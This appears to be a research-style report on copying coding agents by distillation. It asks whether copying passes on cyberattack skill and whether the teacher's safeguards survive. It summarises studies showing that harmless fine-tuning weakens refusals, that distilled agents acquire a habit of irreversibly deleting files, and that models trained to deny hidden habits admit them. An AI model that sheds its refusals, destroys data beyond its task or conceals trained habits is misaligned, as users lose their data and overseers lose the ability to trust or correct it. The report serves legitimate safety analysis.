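The student's size is the most obvious limit on how much it acquires. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, students with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters trained on the same records, and the larger scored 50.4% on Verified against 43.2% for the smaller. Size explains less of the difference between models of different generations. Before any distillation, Qwen3.5-9B came within two points of the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air on Verified, so its original training made up for most of a tenfold difference in size. A copier who starts with a good recent open-weight model therefore has an advantage that doesn't come from the teacher.

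The training data can matter more than the size of the student. Ahmad and colleagues compare several students built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One trained on the SWE-Gym project's data fixed 20.6% of the SWE-bench Verified issues in the OpenHands harness, while SWE-Hero, trained on more than 300,000 trajectories, fixed 62.2% in the same harness. *From Patches to Trajectories* used SWE-Gym's tasks with newer teachers and kept only passing attempts, as is usual, and its 32-billion-parameter student reached 39.6%. The test settings probably differed somewhat, but not by enough to explain the threefold difference between the SWE-Gym student and SWE-Hero.

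Carefully selecting the training attempts helps only a little. Li and colleagues collected ten attempts at each issue and kept the best five, according to a separate check. The student trained on these scored 0.8 points higher on Multilingual and 0.6 higher on Pro than one trained on five unselected attempts per issue.

Covering the right tasks seems to matter more. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports a best-case gain of 10.8 points over the usual filter. When the researchers cut their records to the same number as the filtered ones, the gain fell to 2.8 points. They attribute the other 8 points to the hard issues that the usual filter leaves out. Spending the same computing power on four times as many ordinary attempts did not close the gap. A copier who collects only a teacher's successes will have little data on the problems where the teacher is weakest.

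Some skill carries over to tasks that the records don't cover. Ahmad and colleagues trained one student only on Python attempts. Without written reasoning, it scored 43.1% on Multilingual, which has no Python issues. That was nearly 10 points above the untrained model. The student trained on all nine languages scored 57.1%. When the Python-only student wrote out its reasoning, however, it scored 33.2%, about the same as the untrained model. Scale-SWE-Agent, a different student trained on about 71,000 Python attempts, did well on Verified but failed so often on Pro that Ahmad and colleagues could not give it a meaningful score. A high score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how a student will do on others.

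**Computing power** is the last constraint. Distillation saves a developer some of the work of discovering how to do a task, but someone still has to run the teacher, the sandboxes and the training:

- The teachers in Ahmad and colleagues' collection wrote about 6.8 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $68,000, and the text that a teacher rereads at every turn would cost extra.
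- Li and colleagues used about 1.9 billion tokens to collect just 1,500 attempts, or 1.3 million each, a figure that seems to include what the model read.
- The same team trained its 124-billion-parameter student on 128 of Nvidia's H800 processors.
- He and colleagues needed 1,024 GPU-hours (hours of work by one such processor) for on-policy training of the 9-billion-parameter student and 2,808 for GLM-4.5-Air. Scoring the attempts once in advance brought these down to 416 and 768.

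A university laboratory or a small company could manage the smallest of these runs, which would take 32 processors about 13 hours. None of these figures includes the student's original training. The student had to be able to read and write code before it could learn anything from a trajectory. A copier can download a model that already has that ability, as all of these researchers did, but cannot produce the ability from the teacher's records at this scale.

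### Would a closed frontier model teach as well?

All the training studies above used open-weight teachers, so they avoided some obstacles to copying a closed model. The provider of a closed model can limit the number of attempts, and its API doesn't give the probabilities that on-policy training needs. This leaves the copier with demonstrations, which raised scores on Verified by up to 34 points for Ahmad and colleagues' students but lowered them for Qwen3.5-9B. The provider can also hide the teacher's reasoning, though Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that this may hinder the copier less than expected.

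A frontier model, however, solves harder issues, so its successful attempts cover more of the tasks that a weaker teacher would leave out. It is less certain whether a small student could use that material, because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a strong teacher's reasoning can exceed a student's capacity. The gap between a 27-billion-parameter teacher and a 9-billion-parameter student is modest compared with the gap between a frontier model and a small student.

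The only closed teacher in these studies is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale measured how its student works but did not compare the student's success rate before and after training. The study is evidence that a student can pick up a closed model's habits from its outputs, but it doesn't show how much of the teacher's success the student also acquires.

On Verified, the benchmark that most of these studies share, the open teachers scored close to the closed models of their time. Ahmad and colleagues list MiniMax-M2.5 at 80.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. Results from the open teachers are therefore a fair guide to copying a closed model for ordinary bug-fixing of the kind Verified tests. But if the closed models were better at longer or harder work, their Verified scores barely reflected it, so a student's score on Verified cannot show whether a copy would acquire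 that advantage.

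## Does coding ability carry over into attack ability?

The students in the previous section learned to fix ordinary bugs and were tested on fixing others. The security argument depends on this training also making a student better at attacking systems. Providers refuse many requests for help with an attack but routinely answer coding requests. If coding skill carries over, a copier could collect the training data for an attack-capable agent without sending a suspicious request. OpenAI warns that a model trained on many harmless coding and defensive security outputs may learn skills that also apply to attacks.

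### What repair and attack have in common

To fix the login system in Anthropic's sample task, a programmer finds the code that checks passwords, runs it with an empty password field, and works out why the result is wrong. An attacker trying to get past the login follows the same steps, but at the end exploits the missing check instead of adding it. In both jobs most first ideas fail, so an agent has to remember what it has tried and keep going for dozens of steps. Trajectories contain many examples of agents doing this.

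OpenAI's security work illustrates the overlap between coding ability and attack ability. GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI offers to a limited number of security customers, searched the core of the Linux operating system for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites two press accounts. According to CyberScoop, the model developed exploits, or working methods of using a flaw, for 948 vulnerabilities. According to TechCrunch, the project prepared patches for 948 potential issues. Both could be right, since an exploit is good evidence that a flaw is real, and the software's owner then needs a patch.

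The two tasks are less alike at the start of the job. A repair task begins with a bug report and usually a failing test. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vulnerability has to stay hidden during the project's tests and normal use, and appear only when someone supplies a hostile input. An agent trained on bug reports has practised explaining visible failures, but to find a new vulnerability it must suspect a fault in code that seems to work.

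This difference matters less for flaws that are already public. A published description of a vulnerability gives an attacker roughly what an issue gives a programmer, and some system owners are slow to install the fix. Coding skill should therefore carry over better to exploiting known flaws than to discovering zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't know about.

Even a modest carry-over could matter because, as Lbath and colleagues note, an attacker needs only one weakness and can retry indefinitely, while a defender has to secure everything. A coding agent that fixed only 5% of bugs would be of little use to a programmer. But if an agent can break into 5% of targets and tries 50 of them, it has a 92% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent.

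On the other hand, much of an attack isn't coding. The attacker has to choose a target and learn which systems it runs, and may need to trick an employee or obtain a stolen password to get in. Once inside, the attacker has to avoid being noticed and judge which data is worth taking. Making money from the data takes contacts and organisation. A record of someone repairing a test suite contains almost nothing about these tasks.

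Some attacks hardly involve software flaws. For example, an agent that finds an exposed access key can use it without breaking any code. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report mainly about distillation, mentions that Microsoft has detected AI agents that look for access keys left exposed online.

The non-coding steps of an attack can limit how much coding ability helps. If an attack has 19 technical steps that each succeed 99% of the time and one act of deception that succeeds 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. Perfecting all 19 technical steps would raise that to only 10%. A copied coding agent therefore helps most when the attack is entirely technical or the attacker can handle the other steps.

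### OpenAI's experiment with two students

OpenAI tested part of this argument in an internal study described on 20 November 2026. Two student models started as the same pretrained model and learned from a teacher's work on coding and defensive security tasks. One student trained on what customers normally see, which OpenAI lists as final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces, which OpenAI withholds from customers. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the teacher as being at the level of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

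After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better on tests of cyber skill. The press accounts agree on this, including IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, which covers only this stage.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) calls this stage lightweight and reports that the exact traces gave better results after both stages. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds the condition that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". An inference budget is how much computation a model may use on a task, which for a language model mostly means how much text it may write.

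OKdiario gives the most detailed version. After the second stage, the student with the exact traces was ahead only at the largest budget OpenAI tested, and the student trained on visible outputs did better at smaller ones. The other two accounts read like looser summaries of the same result, so OKdiario's version is probably right. The difference matters because a reader of the shorter accounts would conclude that hidden reasoning always makes a better copy.

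One possible explanation is that the student learned to reason at length from the exact traces. If a test allows 20,000 tokens per task, a student that needs 30,000 to reach an answer will run out, while one trained on summaries might reason more briefly and finish in 15,000. With a limit of 100,000, both could finish, and the longer reasoning might produce better answers. This is a guess, but it fits the results of Ahmad and colleagues, whose best student did better without written reasoning.

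The reversal at smaller budgets is surprising. CNAS explains that a model can solve more of the practice problems in reinforcement learning if it has already had supervised fine-tuning, so it learns from more advanced examples and develops better strategies. If so, a student that is ahead after fine-tuning should extend its lead during reinforcement learning. Perhaps OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage was too light for that, or trial and error may have taught the other student much of what the traces contained.

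According to OKdiario, OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The result supports this for a copier with a large inference budget. For a copier with less to spend, the visible outputs were better training material, and ordinary customers already receive those. OpenAI has a commercial interest in hiding its models' reasoning and, to its credit, reported a result that complicates the case for hiding it.

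The study gives only weak evidence that coding skill becomes attack skill, because it compared two ways of copying the same teacher and so measured how much the hidden reasoning adds to a copy. Measuring what the coding work itself contributes would require the student's score before training, or the score of a third student trained on something unrelated. Neither score appears in the press accounts.

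The two students began as the same model and ended with different scores on cyber tests, so training on coding and defensive work must have changed the cyber skill of at least one of them. It could have raised the score of the student with the traces or lowered the score of the student without them. A drop is plausible because imitating a teacher lowered the scores of He and colleagues' student on all three repair benchmarks.

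The training material also mixed coding with defensive security. A record of someone checking a program for vulnerabilities teaches a model much more about attack than a record of someone repairing a date format. If most of the attack ability came from the security tasks, a copier who collected only ordinary bug fixes would get less of it. Training one student model on coding alone could measure the effect of each kind of task, but the accounts don't describe such a test.

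The accounts also leave out the models' sizes, the scores and the names of the tests, so it is unclear whether the exact traces had an advantage of one point or twenty, or whether the tests measured attack or defence. They report no replication by researchers outside OpenAI. Outside researchers would have trouble repeating the study exactly because OpenAI doesn't release the traces, but they could run a similar comparison with an open-weight teacher, whose reasoning anyone running the model can read.

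### Students that learned to repair vulnerabilities

In August 2026, Lbath and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities published more detail about a related question. They trained three open-weight students on records of teachers repairing security flaws. They then counted how many real vulnerabilities the students repaired in the SEC-bench benchmark, so the scores measure defensive skill.

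Each student trained once with each of two teachers, and every run raised the student's score, by 3.3 to 14.7 points. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, gained the most, improving from 58.0% to 72.7%. Its teacher in that run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored 74.0%, so the student closed 92% of the gap by the measure in the previous section. Ahmad and colleagues' best student closed between a third and two thirds.

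The same teacher helped weaker students far less. Gemma 4 12B rose from 8.7% to 16.7%, closing about 12% of the gap, and the smallest student closed only about 5%. Lbath and colleagues attribute the small student's limited progress to its capacity. As with ordinary repair, a copier needs to start with a capable model.

This result also helps answer the previous section's open question of how much of a closed model's success a student can acquire. GPT-5.4-mini is closed and OpenAI withholds its exact reasoning, so the best student presumably learned from visible outputs. However, the student started only 16 points behind, and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model rather than OpenAI's strongest. Closing the gap to a frontier model would be harder.

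The other teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which taught itself and the two smaller Gemma models. Lbath and colleagues call all three cases self-distillation, although only the 31B model trained on its own successful attempts. They compared the teachers on a second repair benchmark, PatchEval, whose 230 vulnerabilities are in programming languages that the training data didn't cover. GPT-5.4-mini's students beat the self-distilled ones at every size, by 2.4 to 6.7 points.

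On SEC-bench, the smallest student did slightly better with Gemma as its teacher than with the stronger teacher, scoring 10.7% against 9.3%, a difference of two repairs in 150 tasks. Gemma 4 31B also improved by 6.7 points on SEC-bench by training only on its own successes. Some of the benefit therefore comes from practising security repairs and doesn't depend on access to a better model. A provider would not prevent that part of the improvement even if it blocked copying completely.

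In the study, Gemma 4 12B tested its code after an edit on only 21% of the tasks before training and on 83% after training. Its success rate on the tasks where it tested its edits hardly changed, so the whole gain in success came from testing more often. This is a general programming habit that ordinary coding trajectories also teach, so the result bears directly on whether coding habits carry over to security work.

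The 31-billion-parameter student already tested its edits on 93% of the tasks, and most of its gain came from making better repairs. General coding habits may add little to a model that already works methodically, and further progress may depend on security knowledge.

Repairing a vulnerability requires some understanding of how it works, so these students probably also became better at recognising flaws. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that their students have improved cybersecurity capabilities, and argue that other models already have similar capabilities. But they measured repair, and a student can learn to add a missing check without learning to exploit code that lacks it.

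### Better coding models and higher attack scores

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI tested some of its models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI made for coding, scored 76% that November.

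A rise of 49 points in three months looks like strong evidence that better coding makes a better attacker, and greater general reliability could produce a rise that large. Suppose a challenge takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 93.7% of the time will solve about 27% of such challenges, while one that gets each step right 98.6% of the time will solve about 76%. An improvement of five points per step, in skills as ordinary as reading error messages correctly, could therefore produce the whole rise.

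But this comparison alone can't show that coding ability carried over. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a newer model as well as a coding model, so it may also differ from GPT-5 in general reasoning, ability to work for a long time, and the security material in its training. The harness and inference budget could also have changed between the two tests. Any of these could raise the score without any carry-over from coding.

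Capture-the-flag scores are also an imperfect measure of real attack ability. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such tasks are idealised and that skill at them transfers poorly to real software. Someone solving a challenge knows that its designer left a way in, whereas a real target may not have one, and its defenders may respond.

Later comparisons between OpenAI's models use different tests, so they don't extend this series, but they help separate the effects of general skill and security training. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol with further training in security work. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that the new model beat Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits in a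 controlled environment. This suggests that attack ability depends on more than coding and general reasoning.

A general model can score badly on an attack test because it refuses the work, even if it has the skill. On OpenAI's internal test of higher-risk security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while the standard version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5%. Refusals might partly explain the ExploitGym result.

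OpenAI's November comparison of GPT-6 Cyber with Astra avoids the problem. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI claims that the new model beats Astra at most security work, including requests that Astra agrees to carry out. OpenAI was describing a product it was launching, but together with the August result, its claim suggests that models with strong general ability still lack some attack skill, which security training teaches them.

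General ability still matters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models' dangerous capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine describes models rated High as able to help with tasks ranging from complex intrusions to developing zero-day exploits. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached High without the extra training, and that GPT-5.6-Cyber remained at High, below the next level, Critical. The extra training improved the model without raising its level. But Sol may have had security training of its own, so its rating can't be attributed to coding skill alone.

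Moonshot AI allegedly distilled Kimi K3 from an Anthropic model. If so, K3's weak results on cyber exploits would suggest that coding ability carries over into attack ability only to a limited extent. But the results could also mean that Moonshot collected little data relevant to attacks, or that its model was too weak to use what it collected.

A researcher could test this directly and fairly simply by training a copy of an open-weight model on coding trajectories with all security work removed, then comparing it with the original on ordinary repair and simulated attacks. Both versions would need to run in the same harness with the same inference budget and be equally willing to attempt the tasks. The coding studies in the previous section already have suitable pairs of students from before and after training, but their published comparisons concern repair. If attack scores rose nearly as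 much as repair scores, providers would have reason to worry about the copying of even ordinary coding sessions. If attack scores barely moved, providers would need to protect the defensive security sessions instead.

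## Do the teacher's safeguards pass to the student?

A model can have attack skill and still refuse to use it, as the standard GPT-5.6 mostly did in OpenAI's test of higher-risk security requests. A copy with the teacher's skill but not its refusals would be much more useful to an attacker than the teacher. Whether distillation produces such a copy depends on where each safeguard is implemented.

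### Safeguards outside the model and inside it

The classifiers, account checks and monitoring around a closed model stay on the provider's computers and don't appear in records of coding sessions. At most, someone copying the model sees that the provider blocked a request.

Trained refusals show up in the teacher's answers, so a student could in principle learn them. The student may also have its own refusals, because copiers usually start with an open-weight model that its developer has already trained to refuse. Distillation might add the teacher's refusals, leave the student's in place, or weaken the student's.

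Ordinary coding records contain few refusals, and the usual cleaning removes them. A refused task ends without a patch, so it fails the tests and outcome filtering discards it. Ahmad and colleagues kept failed attempts but still discarded those with an empty patch.

### Training on harmless records

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied the medical model Meditron-7B using only harmless answers. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 25,000 answers Meditron had given to ordinary medical questions. They then put 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the student and the original Llama. The teacher gave a substantive answer to 14%, the original Llama to 78% and the student to 94%. A classifier rated 66% of the teacher's answers unsafe, 46% of the original Llama's and 86% of the student's.

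The student clearly did not pick up the teacher's reluctance, but the experiment has several weaknesses. The teacher declined 43 of the 50 requests yet gave 33 unsafe answers, so at least 26 answers must have counted as both, and it is unclear what either measure captures. The teacher was also a poor example of safety. Judging by the totals, the student gave unsafe answers to every request that the teacher had answered unsafely, and to ten more. By one measure of similarity, the student's answers to ordinary medical questions were less like the teacher's than the untrained Llama's were, so it is doubtful that the student learned much from the teacher. The untrained Llama also rarely refused, so training could not have removed many refusals.

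*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studies students that did refuse harmful requests before distillation. The researchers took small chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and distilled a larger model of the same family into each, using about 15,000 everyday instructions. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each student on the same instructions without a teacher. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student carried out on two benchmarks.

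| Student | Benchmark | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

Every student became less safe on both benchmarks, by 4 to 35 points. On two other benchmarks, the losses in safety were between 1.5 and about 8 points. In half of the comparisons, fine-tuning without a teacher reduced safety as much as distillation did, so a good part of the loss comes from further training on harmless material, whoever wrote it. Llama's result on HarmBench is the clearest exception.

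These figures are for training text in the standard chat format, which puts special markers around each speaker's turn. When Budathoki and colleagues left the markers out, the Qwen student kept almost all of its refusals and the Gemma student kept most of them, but the Llama student still rose to 29.8% on HarmBench. A copier who has no interest in safety might therefore preserve or destroy a student's refusals by choosing a format for other reasons.

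Earlier interpretability work, which *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) summarises, found that refusal corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal activations. Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation in the chat format shifted this direction away from the original student's. The student also became worse at internally separating harmful requests from harmless ones. So it seems to have lost some of its ability to recognise requests it should refuse, as well as some of its habit of refusing.

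*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides the closest measurement for coding agents. The researchers fine-tuned models on harmless web and coding tasks. On RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of harmful coding tasks, the success rate rose by 28% and refusals fell by 17%. In the web tasks, the researchers traced the change to the first words of the reply. After fine-tuning, a model was much more likely to open with words about doing the task and then do it. Training on thousands of coding trajectories that all start with the agent setting to work would presumably teach the same opening. The experiment did not copy a specific teacher, so it shows how fragile a student's own refusals are, but not whether a teacher's could replace them.

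### Training on the teacher's refusals

A copier could deliberately collect refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's closed model o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent it about 28,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) in ten languages and trained three open-weight students on its answers. They wanted to make the students safer, but had foreseen that the training might do the opposite. The share of jailbreaks that worked rose from 5.0% to 21.6% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% on Qwen3-8B. A small rise on Llama 3 8B was not statistically significant. The students also lost 5 to 8 points on a test of school mathematics.

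Zhang and colleagues blame part of this on how o1-mini refuses. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe while discussing the sensitive subject in some detail. A small student that imitates boundary answers may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed these answers, the damage shrank, and two of the three students became safer than before training.

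Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, got much better results with a different kind of record. Their teacher, an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, read a written safety policy and reasoned about each jailbreak before answering. A judge model discarded harmful answers, and the student trained on both the reasoning and the refusal. This training, plus some on when to reason and when to answer directly, cut the share of jailbreaks that worked on a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters from 42.8% to 6.9%. Training on the final refusals alone cut it only to 23.3%. The student's mathematics score hardly changed.

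A provider that hides its model's reasoning to protect the model's skills therefore also withholds the material that passed on refusals best in this comparison. This weakens the security argument for hiding the reasoning, but only slightly, because someone copying a model for its attack skill would not want its refusals. Companies that distil their own models have good reason to pass on refusals, and better tools for doing it. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation with a teacher altered to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The students learned the teacher's safety features and still answered harmless requests normally.

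### Habits that pass without appearing in the records

A student can also pick up a trait from records that seem unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. If a teacher's caution transferred this way, a copy might inherit some safety from ordinary coding sessions. Researchers have mostly studied bad traits because they are more worrying.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested this with agents. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or an account was the right thing to do, until it deleted things by habit. This teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. Dang and colleagues discarded every plan that contained a word for deletion or named a deletion tool, and trained the student, a fresh copy of the original Llama,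 on the rest. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. With models of 32 billion parameters, the figures were 22.8% and 6.6%. The smaller student's 35.5% is an average of three repeats of the experiment, which varied widely (8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%). Dang and colleagues say these effects are smaller than those in their initial evaluation, which used only 20 tasks.

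Part of the rise was unrelated to deletion, since a student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks also chose a destructive action first 16.4% of the time. Dang and colleagues explain that both teachers wrote short plans that immediately named one action, and a student that copies this style will sometimes jump to a deletion. They therefore built a second test in which the agent could look around before acting and its tool calls took effect. On that test, the control students fell to about 5%, close to the original model's 3.2%, while the student of the deleting teacher stayed at 24.9%. About a third of that student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something.

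Using a language model to check the remaining plans did not stop the habit from passing to the student. The model found only one more plan to remove out of 1,200. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the habit. One possibility is that the filter's selection of tasks conveyed it, since the filter removed between 39% and 84% of the 8-billion-parameter teacher's plans. But with the larger models the filter removed little, and the habit still passed.

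The students still almost always obeyed prompts that forbade deletion, except in one condition, where they destroyed something 14.1% of the time. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions. On tasks that called for deletion, its student chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The student may simply have imitated the teacher, because the filter had left the teacher's reversible actions in the records. Even so, the result suggests that a careful working habit can pass to a student when the records show it. An agent that makes a backup before changing a database may well pass that habit to its copy, but the habit would not stop the copy from attacking someone else's database.

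*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a related experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After training on tool-use records that included harmful actions, the model leaked information in a simulated scenario about 24% of the time, up from 4.6%. Filtering out the harmful actions made no real difference. Training on records that were harmless from the start also raised the rate, to 15.5%, so more than half of the rise came from training on agent records of any kind. The effect appeared only in particular scenarios.

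### Why some traits do not pass

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found that a student model did not pick up its teacher's political censorship. They work for CTGT, a company that trains models for finance. The teacher, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash, avoids or softens politically sensitive answers about China. The researchers paired each sensitive question with a similar one about another country, for example matching the famine of China's Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine, and had four judge models score every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs of political questions, the teacher's answers about China scored 45.5 points higher than its answers about other countries. For the student, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.4 points before training on the teacher's financial reasoning and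 −1.4 afterwards.

CTGT promotes the resulting models, so it benefits from finding them free of censorship, but it has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, which makes the result easier to check. A more serious problem is that a version of GPT-OSS trained on its own corrected answers did just as well at financial reasoning as the version distilled from DeepSeek. The student may have learned little of anything from DeepSeek, which would make the missing censorship less surprising.

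Even so, censorship is the trait in these studies that most resembles a safety refusal. In both cases, a developer trains a model to avoid certain subjects, and the model behaves normally on everything else. If a student trained on financial records doesn't learn to avoid questions about Tiananmen, one trained on bug-fixing records probably won't learn to refuse requests for an exploit.

The most likely explanation for the conflict with the deletion study is the starting model. In Dang and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher and student began as the same model, while CTGT's pair came from different companies. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared the two situations more directly in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They took 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a secret habit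 that it had been trained to deny, and trained students on their answers to ordinary chat questions. When asked directly, the teachers admitted their habits 22% of the time on average, while students built on the same Llama model peaked at 65%. Removing every training example that displayed the habit made no significant difference. Most of the gain disappeared when the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a different pretrained base.

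Dang and colleagues' suggested explanation is that a student learning to match its teacher moves towards the teacher's parameters, and models with similar parameters may share behaviours that the training text never shows. A student that started from different parameters would not move towards the teacher's in this way. One of their results seems to contradict this, because a Qwen student of the Llama teacher with the deletion habit chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%. But one of its three runs fell well below the starting figure, and the random-task control, which had no deletion habit to pass on, had raised a Llama student's rate by 15 points, so the nine-point rise could easily be an effect of style.

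The training method also affects what the student picks up. Prasanna and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for its 20 most likely tokens at each step, which in their preliminary tests passed on more of the habit than training on text alone. In separate experiments, they trained students on mathematics using a teacher with a hidden preference for a particular animal. Making more passes over a smaller set of examples preserved the gain in mathematics while passing on much less of the preference. So did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the unwanted trait so that the student doesn't adopt it as a default.

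Whether a trait passes to the student may also depend on whether it is a general default or a response to particular requests. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to destroy things only when a trigger phrase appeared. Its students did not inherit the habit, but the researchers warn that the teacher had learned it only weakly. Refusals also depend on the request. Prasanna and colleagues report a partial counterexample, in which students trained on single exchanges could describe a habit that appears only in long conversations, though being able to describe a habit is not the same as having it.

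Someone copying a closed model through its API normally has a different starting model and sees only the text of the answers. Under those conditions, traits that aren't visible in the data, good or bad, should pass only weakly to the student. A company has more reason to worry about such traits when it distils its own model into a smaller one of the same family, with full access to the teacher's probabilities.

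### What the claim of lost safeguards rests on

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a paper on making reasoning harder to copy, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) write that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety alignment. They cite two papers for this. Jahan and Sun's medical study used 50 handwritten requests and a teacher that was often unsafe. Shi and colleagues did not measure lost alignment, and they used distillation to make small models safer. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar claim without giving data.

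No experiment is needed to show that a student loses the teacher's classifiers, account checks and monitoring. Several groups have measured how much a student's own refusals weaken, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and found losses ranging from almost nothing to 35 points. Only Jahan and Sun's study and, by analogy, CTGT's support the claim that a teacher's refusals fail to pass through harmless records. The industry worries about an agent copied from a closed frontier model and then asked to attack a system. None of these studies tested such a copy, so the claim that the teacher's safeguards would not pass to it is an inference from their results. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* points to the general reason for this gap, which is that evaluations of distilled models check whether the student kept the teacher's skills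 and ignore its safety.

The inference is reasonable, but whether it is exactly right may not matter much for a published copy. Even harmless training can weaken refusals, so anyone who has the parameters can end up with a model that refuses less, whatever safeguards the copy inherited. Refusals do more good in a copy that its owner keeps behind an API, where users cannot retrain it and the owner can add classifiers and account checks.

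## Does this lower the barrier to cyberattacks in practice?

A published copy that can carry out cyberattacks and rarely refuses is a new danger only if it reaches people who could not already carry out the same attacks, or could not do so as cheaply or as often.

### What an attacker needs

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. For judging a copied agent, it is simpler to treat the barrier as five things an attacker needs: expertise, labour, time, money and access to a capable model.

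Models have already replaced some expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in 2023 models could do security tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began completing tasks that typically require ten years or more.

Labour and time limit how many targets an attacker can try. One of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. Suppose, using invented figures, that a skilled intruder's time is worth $100 an hour. The attack then costs $2,000, and targets worth less than that aren't worth attacking. If an agent costs $50 a run and succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $500, so many more targets become worthwhile. Meserole (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum, warned a House subcommittee in testimony titled *The AI Security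 Landscape* that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort before, and that automation will probably change this.

Copying most directly affects who can get a capable model. The provider of a closed model can refuse a request or close an account, but no provider can do either once an attacker is running a downloaded model. The model also replaces some of the expertise, labour and time an attack takes. The attacker still has to arrange servers to work from and find a way to profit from the stolen data.

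Running a downloaded model still costs money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on data-centre processors. A small criminal group would probably rent a model that size from a hosting company, which could in principle notice its activity. A small distilled student needs much less hardware, so it would be easier to run in private but also weaker.

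### How far downloadable models trail

Evaluators measure the gap between open and closed models by giving both the same tests, finding the closed model whose scores are closest to the open model's, and counting the months between the two release dates.

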